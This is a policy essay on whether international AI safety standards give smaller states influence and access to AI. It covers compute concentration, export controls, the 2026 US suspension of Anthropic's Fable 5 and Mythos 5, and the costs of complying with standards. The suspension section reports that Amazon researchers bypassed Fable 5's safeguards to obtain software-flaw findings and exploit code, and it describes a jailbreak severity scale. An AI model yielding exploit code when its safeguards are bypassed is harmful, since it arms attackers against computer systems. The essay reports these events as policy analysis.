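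The African Union has had most success among its own members. It endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and by April 2025 its technical assistance had helped 22 member states begin drafting national strategies in line with the continental one, according to ITU. A country must know what it wants before it can ask others to change the texts they have written, and a country with a strategy has at least decided that.

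Outside Africa, Africans have taken part mostly through seats on international bodies. Besides the experts on the UN panel, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs a new commission on AI whose members include an African Union commissioner and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. They are its largest group of policymakers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another commission for global AI governance*, which adds that it is not yet clear how the commission will work in practice.

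More practical requests have had less success. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asked on Africa's behalf for sessions of the Dialogue in places that African participants could reach, but the General Assembly had already assigned the first two meetings to Geneva and New York. South Africa joined China and Cuba in a paper to ITU, *Enhancing the Joint Efforts on AI Capacity-Building of ITU* (2025), which asked the agency to bring its scattered AI training together for developing countries. WAICO promises similar help, and an African trade group welcomed it for that reason, as ITEdgeNews reported in *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*.

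Kenya has perhaps come closest to changing a testing method. It belongs to the institutes' network, whose joint tests covered Kiswahili and showed that AI judges were unusually unreliable in it. This gives anyone writing rules for automated scoring a documented reason to require human checks in that language. One such result may help Kenyan users more than signing several declarations would, though nothing yet obliges developers to act on it.

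### Does hosting the meeting give a country influence?

Turbov and his colleagues at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, ASEAN and NATO. They expected the documents to split along geopolitical lines but found similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection and help for workers. Turbov argues that whoever convenes the talks can shape the agenda and decide whose concerns guide the debate. He says ASEAN, his main example, deals with the US, China and India on its own terms and so has more influence than its technology would suggest.

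Turbov also thinks that countries can cooperate without identical rules. To make AI use transparent, APEC economies rely on officials who authorise it, ASEAN relies on telling people when a system affects a decision about them, and the African Union relies on explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov would treat these approaches as equivalent if each lets people examine and contest a decision. This would suit smaller states, which could keep rules that fit their own institutions.

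The argument is stronger for loan applications than for frontier models. Two countries can have different rules for explaining a refused loan and both protect the applicant. But stopping a model that can automate a cyberattack does little good if the developer can release it in a neighboring country, so limits on dangerous abilities have to be the same, or nearly the same, wherever a developer might go. Agreement on broad priorities is also weak evidence that governments would agree on such limits.

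The main objection to Turbov is that those who develop the models still make the rules. Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe warned in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) that summits often produce symbolic and voluntary commitments, and that influential players could dominate the process and shape the rules from the top down. She has largely been right since then about the rules that matter most for a race, because frontier developers still write their own thresholds. A country hosting a summit can put those thresholds on the agenda but cannot make developers disclose the tests behind them.

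SC 42 is a partial exception, since Ireland leads more of its groups than the United States or China. However, its standards mostly concern vocabulary, management and methods, so smaller states have the most influence over the standards that restrain frontier developers least. Leading groups could still help them over time, because the early choices in a test method are hard to reopen once a law refers to it.

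### A remedy from food standards

Food regulators faced the same problem earlier. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies (FAO and WHO) run jointly, sets international food standards, including limits on pesticide residues and additives. In 1995, new world trade rules made Codex standards the benchmark for judging food import restrictions. If a country missed the meetings, a limit written without it could then keep its crops out of foreign markets.

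In 2003 FAO and WHO opened a trust fund to pay for delegates from developing countries and former communist economies. Over the next 12 years it sent more than 2,000 people to Codex meetings. Evaluators credited it with widening attendance but found less progress in what delegates could contribute. Many came from countries with no working national committee to prepare a position, and without one, a delegate can do little more than listen. Countries also struggled to keep attending after their support ended.

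One of the fund's smaller projects also paid to test sorghum for mould toxins in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan, so that Codex could consider data from countries that depend on the crop instead of relying on samples from elsewhere. FAO and WHO took a similar approach with the fund as a whole. Its successor, which began in 2016, gives countries multi-year grants to build their own food-standards bodies rather than mainly buying plane tickets.

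An AI fund that copied the first model would pay for delegates to attend meetings in Geneva. One that copied the second would pay for a small team in Nairobi or Kampala to test models in local languages, prepare national positions and keep the same expert on a drafting group until the standard was published. Donors would need to let the team choose its own positions, especially if the money came from frontier developers or their governments. The team would also need computing power and permission to test the models, whereas a food laboratory can buy sorghum to test at a market.

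## Whether standards give smaller states access to AI itself

"Access to AI" can mean four things, which differ greatly in cost and require different people's consent. The testing team in Nairobi would need permission to examine a model. A Kenyan hospital needs a model it can afford to use every day, a local start-up might want to adapt one to Kiswahili, and the government might want to train its own.

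| Kind of access | What a country needs | What usually stands in the way | What a safety standard can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a finished model | Money, electricity and an internet connection | Price, poor performance in local languages, or a refusal of service | Help if the supplier refuses out of fear of misuse |
| Testing a model | Skilled examiners, some compute and permission | Developers and their governments | Oblige developers to admit examiners |
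| Adapting a model | Its parameters or a paid service, plus local data | Too little data, few specialists, closed models | Very little |
| Training a frontier model | Thousands of advanced chips, power and expert staff | Cost and export controls | Almost nothing |

### Using, testing and adapting

A standard could make a model safer for a hospital's patients, but it would not lower the model's price or connect a rural clinic to the internet. The ITU estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Safety standards therefore do not address the main obstacles to using AI in most poor countries.

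A standard can help most with testing, because the main obstacle there is permission. Without a duty to admit examiners, even a very good testing body depends on goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards of Fable 5 before its launch. In late September 2026, the White House asked American developers to stop giving the institute unreleased models, arguing that the United States should test American products first. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reported that Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the administration had reversed its request after a British minister lobbied Washington.

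The interruption lasted only about two weeks, but few smaller states could lobby as effectively as Britain. France tried a collective approach. It proposed a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States would not join the other six members in a statement supporting the plan. A White House official called it vague and worried about bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). France intended to try again in December.

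Adapting a model is much cheaper than building one, because the original developer has already paid for the hardest part. In 2023 Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan maternal health organisation, adapted Meta's Llama to Kiswahili to help answer mothers' questions. Singapore's national AI programme has built models for South-East Asian languages on top of Alibaba's Qwen. Both projects needed a foreign company to publish its model's parameters, and neither needed a safety certificate.

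### Why a standard does not bring the means to train

The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times by Nicolas Miailhe, who organises talks on AI safety. That leaves about 5% for the other 160 or so UN members, including Japan, Britain and the Gulf states.

The American and Chinese figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued large AI computing clusters up to March 2025. The shares are now somewhat old, and they are approximate because the dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. They are also based on where the machines are, not who owns them. American companies own data centres in many other countries, so they probably control more than 75%.

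Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the chips and energy for the final training run of GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million. They found that such costs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a frontier run three years after GPT-4 would cost about $550 million. A developer also has to pay for experiments and failed runs, and it needs far more money upfront if it buys its chips instead of renting them.

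Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that is well behind today's frontier, took about 31 million hours of computing time on H100 chips. A small country that bought 750 H100s, for about $23 million at 2025 prices, would need more than four and a half years to train a model of that size using all of them. A safety standard would describe how to test the finished model, but it would not supply more chips.

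A good safety record does not give a state unrestricted access to advanced chips either. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control bureau announced the rule China criticised on remote access to advanced chips. The rule restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies, and it also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Singapore and the Emirates had both endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' Call, and Singapore had also run joint safety tests for the institutes' network.

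The American concern was that chips, or the use of them, would end up with Chinese companies. The rule describes Singapore and four of the other countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Skill in testing models does not reduce that risk. In those five countries, the rule exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company if the seller reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre in Jakarta can therefore get chips more easily by belonging to an American company than by meeting a safety standard.

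The United States once planned to let countries buy more AI chips if they met its security conditions. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let most countries buy up to about 50,000 advanced chips, or twice as many if their governments aligned export controls and technology security with Washington's. Companies that met American security requirements could have bought up to 320,000 over two years. The United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it with the November 2026 rule, so nobody learned how well the exchange would have worked. Its conditions also dealt far more with preventing theft and smuggling than with whether people used the chips safely.

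### How foreign users lost two American models

The US government can restrict finished models as well as chips. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for finding weaknesses in their own computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

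The order was based on export law. Under the deemed export rule, giving a foreigner in the United States access to a technology counts as exporting it. The European AI Forum explained this rule when it complained that Europeans had no right of appeal. The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

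Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept very little dangerous knowledge from foreigners. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this claim, and the government has not published its own evidence.

Anthropic then trained a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for foreign partners. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to an Axios report carried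 in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

In mid-July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approved companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In either case, there was no published rule on how a foreign hospital could qualify for access.

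### Trusted partners

The cut-off came three days before the G7 summit in Evian, France. Several delegations at the summit talked, mainly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about a plan to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, a diplomat told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides would gain if Europeans could use the best models, because the European and American financial systems were so closely connected, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

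No published list of partners or entry requirements appears to have followed, and access has widened case by case. By early July the EU had a restricted OpenAI model for cyber defence and was still asking for Mythos. In November OpenAI announced it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cyber models. It was already working with the EU's cybersecurity agency and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. Ties to the United States explain this choice of partners better than any safety standard does.

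A standard could still serve as a credential, a recognised proof that a user can handle a restricted model. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati foreign ministry official, told Axios that partners should help to set the controls. Countries would then apply "similar standards in controlling such technologies, rather than having something that gets imposed". Suppose Kenya's national cybersecurity team wanted a restricted model to search hospital networks for flaws. An arrangement of this kind could work as follows:

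1. Governments and developers agree on conditions for using restricted models, such as vetted staff, secure computers, complete logs and a ban on sharing access.
2. An independent assessor inspects the Kenyan team and certifies that it meets them.
3. The developer lets the team use the model on named networks and monitors what it does.
4. If the team breaks a condition, the assessor can suspend the certificate, and the team can appeal.
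5. The US government promises not to cut off certified users except on grounds agreed beforehand.

The last step would be the most valuable to Kenya and the hardest to obtain. The June order covered all foreigners, however careful, apparently because the government was concerned about the model's safeguards, so a certificate showing that a Kenyan team was trustworthy would not have helped. A credential gives dependable access only if it also limits what the supplier's government can do.

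In that case, a shared way to judge the model's weaknesses might have helped more than any certificate for its users. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could discover it. If weaker models really could find the same flaws, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, and officials would have had a reason to ask for a repair before a recall. But a developer should not be the sole judge of its own product. The companies drafting the scale are also mostly American, so smaller states may again receive a standard they did not help write.

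### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known case of countries accepting inspections in return for technology. It took effect in 1970 and recognises only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Under Article VI, members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

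The countries without weapons did receive some help. The IAEA assists roughly 150 countries and territories a year, mostly in areas such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. In the 1990s it helped rid Zanzibar's main island of the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, by releasing males sterilised with radiation. Although the treaty established a general right to technology, the most valuable equipment, such as power reactors, came mainly through deals between individual governments and companies. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that suppliers chose their partners largely for strategic reasons, favouring allies and the enemies of their enemies.

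Countries without nuclear weapons that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had several complaints. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened controls on sales of the most sensitive technology. Many developing countries objected that a closed group was restricting their right under the treaty to peaceful nuclear technology. They also pointed out that the IAEA funds inspections from compulsory contributions but most of its technical help from voluntary ones. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, which gave it much of the trade that members had given up weapons to get.

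The treaty also did not stop the race between the superpowers. The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 38,000 in 1970 to more than 60,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union accounted for the increase, while the American total fell slightly, although the United States added thousands of warheads to its long-range forces. Article VI contained no numbers or dates, so neither government had clearly broken it.

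President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building them. An AI treaty on this model might limit the number of countries in the race without slowing the two leading countries.

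The basic exchange could carry over to AI, with a country opening its data centres to inspectors in return for chips or models. Peaceful and dangerous uses would be much harder to tell apart, though. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, so inspectors can measure the enrichment level. By contrast, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different safeguards but the same underlying model.

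Smaller states would also have less to bargain with than some non-nuclear states had in 1968. West Germany, Sweden and Japan could have built nuclear weapons, so the superpowers wanted their signatures on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kenya has no frontier AI programme to give up. It can offer inspections, a market and a promise not to host laboratories that are avoiding rules elsewhere, but these probably matter less to the United States or China. The Netherlands and South Korea, which supply essential chipmaking machines and memory chips, could ask for much more.

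A supplier can also withdraw AI much faster than a reactor. A country that already has a reactor and fuel can keep producing electricity for months or years, but Anthropic had to disable its models immediately when it received the June directive. A useful AI bargain would therefore have to guarantee continuing service and specify how much compute or which models members receive. It could fund these benefits from the same compulsory budget as inspections. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would by default approve members' requests to buy chips, but that would not help a country that cannot afford them.

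### Access without a safety standard

Smaller states have other ways to get AI, and whether they would accept a demanding standard depends partly on how good these are.

| Route | Access it can bring | Who can withdraw it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Using, testing and adapting | Nobody, once people have copies | Misuse is hard to prevent |
| Pooled compute and joint models | All four, if the pool is large enough | The members, or whoever supplies the chips | High cost and slow negotiations |
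| American export packages | Mainly using and adapting | The US government and the suppliers | Lasting dependence |
| Benefit-sharing funds | Whatever donors agree to pay for | The donors | Uncertain money |

Open-weight models already give smaller states the most independence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Running one still costs money. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital group that wanted to run the full model on its own H100s would need two servers, at about $500,000. Smaller models are much cheaper and often good enough.

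A four-month delay hardly matters to a clinic that summarises patient records, but it matters far more in cyber defence. Once an open-weight model can find the same software flaws as a restricted one, criminals can use it too. By then, organisations with the restricted model may have spent four months repairing their systems, while everyone else can only start using such a model to find flaws when attackers can. This is the main reason for a smaller state to want trusted access even if it can download nearly equivalent models later.

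Publishing a model's parameters conflicts with strict safety standards. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 within weeks because every request goes through computers it controls. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control once people have downloaded it. A standard that requires developers to correct or withdraw a dangerous model would therefore rule out open release, and smaller states would lose the only kind of model that no foreign government can switch off.

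A standard could reduce the conflict by allowing open release of models below a set threshold of dangerous ability. Most medical, educational and office uses would probably be unaffected, at least at first. But general models tend to improve at many tasks together, so the models best at medicine may also cross a threshold for cyberattacks. To persuade smaller states to accept such a limit, governments could guarantee them use of the models that developers are no longer allowed to publish. Without that guarantee, a smaller state that signs would give up access it already has in return for only a promise of safety.

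Pooling resources could give smaller states access to AI that a standard cannot. "No middle power can individually match U.S. or Chinese AI capabilities", according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), but middle powers can preserve some freedom of choice by working together. The existing projects are small or at an early stage. In a February 2026 joint statement on the Norwegian government's website, the Canadian and Norwegian ministers committed to exploring Norway's entry into a Sovereign Technology Alliance and joint work on frontier models. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open models, began in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, less than the estimated cost of GPT-4's final training run two years earlier.

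The EU plans larger "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If these were H100s, one centre could repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in about 13 days. A rich group of countries could therefore reach the necessary scale, although it would still have to buy most of its chips from American companies. A poorer country would need the members to admit it on terms it could afford. CERN, the European physics laboratory on which many proposals are modelled, bases members' contributions on national income.

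Miailhe argues that middle powers should also pool their testing. A joint testing centre would cost far less than a joint frontier model, and it would give members some independent knowledge of the systems they buy. The centre would still need developers' permission to test closed models, an obstacle that a safety standard is best placed to remove.

American export packages may deliver equipment sooner. In July 2025 Trump ordered his administration to promote exports of complete AI systems, including chips, data centres, models and applications. In a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories of an AI Opportunity Partnership say they will explore exporting such systems jointly and widening access to compute. They also promise "pro-innovation regulation", so a country that joins may find it harder to support a standard that delays AI releases.

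Such partnerships do not guarantee access to the best models either. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the United States was still restricting their access to frontier models. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

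Benefit-sharing funds would suit countries with little to offer a pool or an alliance. In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to provide compute, models and training where countries lack them. At 2025 prices, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s, not counting buildings, power and staff. Those chips could repeat Meta's 2024 training run in about 40 days, or they could serve adapted models to many schools and clinics for years. A fund meant to help the most people would usually use them for schools and clinics, so even generous sharing might leave recipients without frontier models of their own.

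## How standards can shut smaller states out

A country that obtains models and chips may still be shut out of AI markets if its companies cannot afford to prove that they meet the standard. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a company pays about the same whether it has ten customers or ten million. For example, testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks takes the same work however many people later buy it.

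Suppose an audit costs $500,000 a year. A company with $10 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin would spend 5% of its revenue, or half its profit, on the audit. A company with $10 billion in revenue and the same margin would spend 0.005% of its revenue, or 0.05% of its profit. Even if the larger company had so many systems that its audit cost 20 times as much, it would spend only 0.1% of its revenue, a fiftieth of the smaller company's percentage.

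Fixed costs are also a heavier burden for the governments of small countries. A testing unit with a budget of $5 million a year would cost Moldova about $2 per inhabitant and Germany about 6 cents.

### What happened to exporters

AI standards are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on trade, but economists have studied food and product standards for decades. Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson used a World Bank survey of firms in 16 developing countries and found that meeting foreign requirements took an average fixed outlay of $425,000, or 4.7% of value added (what a firm's own work adds to the materials it buys). For a firm a tenth of the average size, the same outlay would be 47% of value added. Running costs mattered much less, since a 1% increase in compliance investment raised them by only 0.06% to 0.13%.

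*Product Standards and Firms' Export Decisions* (Fernandes, Ferro and Wilson, 2015) covers all exporting firms in 42 developing countries and compares pesticide limits for 243 farm products in 63 importing countries between 2006 and 2012. Where the limits abroad were stricter than those at home, firms were less likely to export and more likely to leave the market, and small exporters were affected most. The effect was weaker where other firms from the same country already sold the same product, perhaps because newcomers could learn from them.

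*The Effect of Product Standards on Agricultural Exports* covers 61 importing countries and 66 products. Stricter limits made two countries less likely to trade a product at all, but mostly did not change how much they traded if they did. This is consistent with exporters paying most of the cost of compliance when they enter a market. However, Fernandes and colleagues found that export values fell as well, so some of the cost probably recurs with each shipment.

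Predictions of harm can also be wrong. Aflatoxins, poisons from moulds that grow on groundnuts and grain, can cause liver cancer. In 2002 the EU set a common limit of 2 parts per billion for the most toxic kind in edible groundnuts, while the Codex food standard implied a limit of about 10. World Bank economists had predicted that the stricter rules would cut African exports of cereals, nuts and dried fruit to Europe by 64%, or about $670 million a year, compared with the Codex standard. The World Bank put the expected benefit at about 1.4 fewer cancer deaths a year per billion people.

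In *Aflatoxin Redux* (2010), Xiong and Beghin tested this prediction using groundnut trade between nine African and 14 European countries from 1989 to 2006, and found no significant effect. The earlier study had only one set of limits for each country, so it could not measure the effect of changing a limit, and it left out pairs of countries that did not trade. Xiong and Beghin concluded that supply problems at home held African exporters back more than the EU's limit did. A country short of electricity and engineers may likewise export few AI services whatever the standard requires.

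Producers who do meet a standard often gain. In *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes*, a part of its *World Development Report 2025*, the World Bank reviews 28 studies of firms that adopted standards. All 12 results on sales growth were positive, as were 13 of 16 on profits and four of six on exports. But better-run firms are more likely to seek certificates, which probably makes some of these gains look larger than they are. In Colombia, coffee farmers who joined a Nespresso programme had to invest an extra $297 per hectare, and their gross earnings were 10% higher than those of other farmers.

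The gains from stricter standards may not go to the smallest producers. *Trade, Standards, and Poverty* (Maertens and Swinnen, 2009) used company and household surveys from Senegal's vegetable trade. Exports grew sharply as standards tightened, and rural poverty fell, but exporters moved production from small contract farmers to large estates, so more poor families gained through wages than through selling their own crops. *Private Standards, Trade and Poverty* (Colen, Maertens and Swinnen, 2012) found that certification brought Senegalese workers higher daily wages and longer employment, though not more secure contracts. A Kenyan AI industry could likewise export more under a demanding standard and still lose its smallest firms.

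A standard can also lead people to avoid regulation. The East African Community adopted common aflatoxin limits, but meeting them was so costly and complicated that people traded much of the region's food outside the regulatory system, according to the World Bank's *Boosting Africa's Food Supply*. If certified AI models cost too much, clinics and small businesses may quietly use uncertified ones.

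### Why trade law favours international standards

Exporters struggle most when every market has different rules. The World Bank estimates that the average number of technical regulations an exporter must meet to enter a foreign market has risen from two to nine over the past three decades. One Pakistani textile manufacturer pays about $5,000 a year for each of 15 sustainability standards and labels, many of which overlap. If its buyers accepted a single audit, it could save up to $70,000 a year.

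The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, is meant to limit this problem. A government may regulate products for safety, but it must not discriminate between trading partners or restrict trade more than its aim requires. It must also base its rules on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A safety rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects must prove otherwise.

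These rules helped Peru win a case against the EU in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species instead of basing its rule on a Codex standard, which let Peru sell its own species under names such as "Peruvian sardines". But the same rules can hurt a small exporter. If an international AI standard requires tests that a Ugandan company cannot afford, and the EU copies the standard into law, Uganda will find it harder to challenge that law than one the EU had written on its own.

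Who wrote the standard also matters. In a dispute over tuna labels, WTO judges ruled in 2012 that a body must be open to all WTO members for its standards to count as international. ISO's standards would probably qualify, but a pass mark set by ten friendly safety institutes might not.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, not services. It would apply to a scanner that contains AI, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, for which WTO rules on standards are looser. The EU still notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers in 2021, which gave other governments a chance to comment.

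### What the AI Act might cost a small firm

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's cost concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to build one, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

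The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, used the top of that range to warn that a small firm could face costs of up to €400,000. For a firm with €10 million in revenue and a 10% margin, that would be 40% of its profit. Researchers at the Brussels think tank objected that many firms already have a quality system and would only need to extend it. Medical device makers, for example, must have one by law, but a new software company may not have one.

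All these figures are forecasts published before legislators settled the final text. Experience with a comparable law suggests that the high estimates are not absurd. Pakistani makers of surgical instruments face first-year costs of up to €200,000 under the EU's medical device rules, according to the World Bank (2025).

### Too few testers, too few languages

The fee for a certificate is often a small part of the cost of getting certified. The World Bank found that certification to ISO's environmental management standard costs about $3,000 to $11,500 in Germany and $700 to $5,000 in Ethiopia. Training, consultants and new equipment are a greater burden for firms in poor countries, and a firm with no suitable laboratory nearby has to send its samples abroad. Ethiopia has fewer than 100 auditors for ISO's general quality standard, compared with more than 12,000 in Germany.

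AI auditing is new. It was only in July 2025 that ISO and IEC published requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Those auditors check how companies manage AI, so a country that wanted to test models for dangerous abilities would need different specialists, who are scarcer.

Testing in more languages makes a standard more expensive to meet. The safety institutes' joint test of safeguards covered ten of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and it needed native speakers to correct the AI judge. Suppose that preparing and checking such tests costs $200,000 per language for each new model. A developer with $50 million of sales in German could easily afford this, but one with $150,000 of sales in Kinyarwanda would lose money by running the tests and might stop serving Rwanda instead. If Kenya won a clause requiring tests in its languages, the clause could therefore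 protect its users or leave them without the product, depending on who pays for the tests.

### Do large developers want the rules?

Critics say that large AI companies support regulation because it will burden smaller competitors more. Standards have favored dominant companies in other industries. The World Bank reports that cement standards in Nigeria limited competition and benefited the dominant producer, Dangote. In AI, the Bank cites reports that some large technology companies join many national standards bodies to increase their influence, hiring local consultancies where they have no offices.

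In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI models. Later that year the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun accused leading developers of using talk of catastrophe to obtain rules that would hold back open models. LeCun's employer at the time, Meta, published such models and so also had a stake in the outcome.

The large AI companies' lobbying only partly fits the charge that they support regulation to keep small rivals out. OpenAI's Sam Altman told US senators in 2023 that the rules should spare small companies, and Time reported that June that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to lighten the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a Californian safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI would have had no reason to seek lighter European rules if it mainly wanted to keep small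 rivals out, though a company can oppose strict rules and still welcome milder ones that its rivals find expensive.

A better way to judge whether a company supports rules to protect itself from competitors is to look at whom those rules burden most. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law whose most extensive requirements apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic more than a newcomer. The risk that rules will protect large companies is probably greater in technical committees, where those companies supply many of the experts and few outsiders notice when a test suits one company's way of working.

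### Four remedies and their weaknesses

Thresholds are the most direct way to exempt small companies. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts such a model takes on the same kind of duties as the original developer only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take a Kenyan start-up with 100 H100 chips about four years.

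Compute is an unreliable sign of danger. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although it was among the best open models of its time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 4 × 10²³ in three years. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold and regulate smaller companies too, or keep it and miss dangerous models.

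A threshold based on capability would reflect the danger better, but a company would have to pay for tests to find out whether the rules cover it. A cheap screening test could clear most small models, as long as developers could not easily train a model to fail it on purpose. A revenue threshold like California's is easy to check, but it can miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

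Mutual recognition means that countries accept each other's test results, so a company takes each test only once. The World Bank finds that new standards abroad generally reduce developing countries' exports unless the importing countries harmonise their rules or recognise each other's. But recognising a test does not lower the pass mark, and governments need to trust the foreign tester. In 94% of low-income countries, the national standards body also takes part in testing or certification, which can create a conflict of interest and make that trust harder to earn. If the EU and Japan recognised each other's AI tests but not Kenya's, Kenyan firms would be at a greater disadvantage than before.

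Shared testing facilities spread the fixed cost. If ten countries split the testing unit's $5 million annual cost equally, each would pay $500,000 a year. But the company still has to pay for its own documentation, staff and repairs, and it may have to wait. If a centre can test 20 systems a year and receives 60 applications, some companies would wait three years to enter the market. Member countries would also have to agree on whose companies go first.

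Later deadlines give countries time to train auditors, and the ozone treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years. The World Bank similarly recommends letting small firms start with a basic tier of requirements and work upwards, and cites a Rwandan programme that helps them do this. But exporters gain little from a later deadline at home if foreign buyers demand compliance sooner. Ten years is also a very long time in AI. A late deadline for office software would do little harm, but one for models that can automate cyberattacks would let developers release them legally in countries that had extra time.

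### If only frontier developers had to comply

The objection that standards shut out smaller states would mostly not apply to a standard that bound only frontier developers. If compliance cost $20 million per model, that would be less than 4% of the roughly $550 million that a frontier training run would cost if costs followed the trend since 2016. A company that could afford the run could therefore afford the tests. A Kenyan clinic or a start-up that adapted the model would not pay for the tests directly.

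Private buyers could still demand certification that the law does not require. In farming, the World Bank finds that buyers' own standards tend to be stricter than the law, and suppliers have to meet them to keep their contracts. Similarly, a European bank might demand an AI certificate from a legally exempt Ghanaian software supplier so that someone else answers for any mistake. Regulators could reduce this risk by stating that a company may rely on the frontier developer's test results for any parts of the model the company has not changed.

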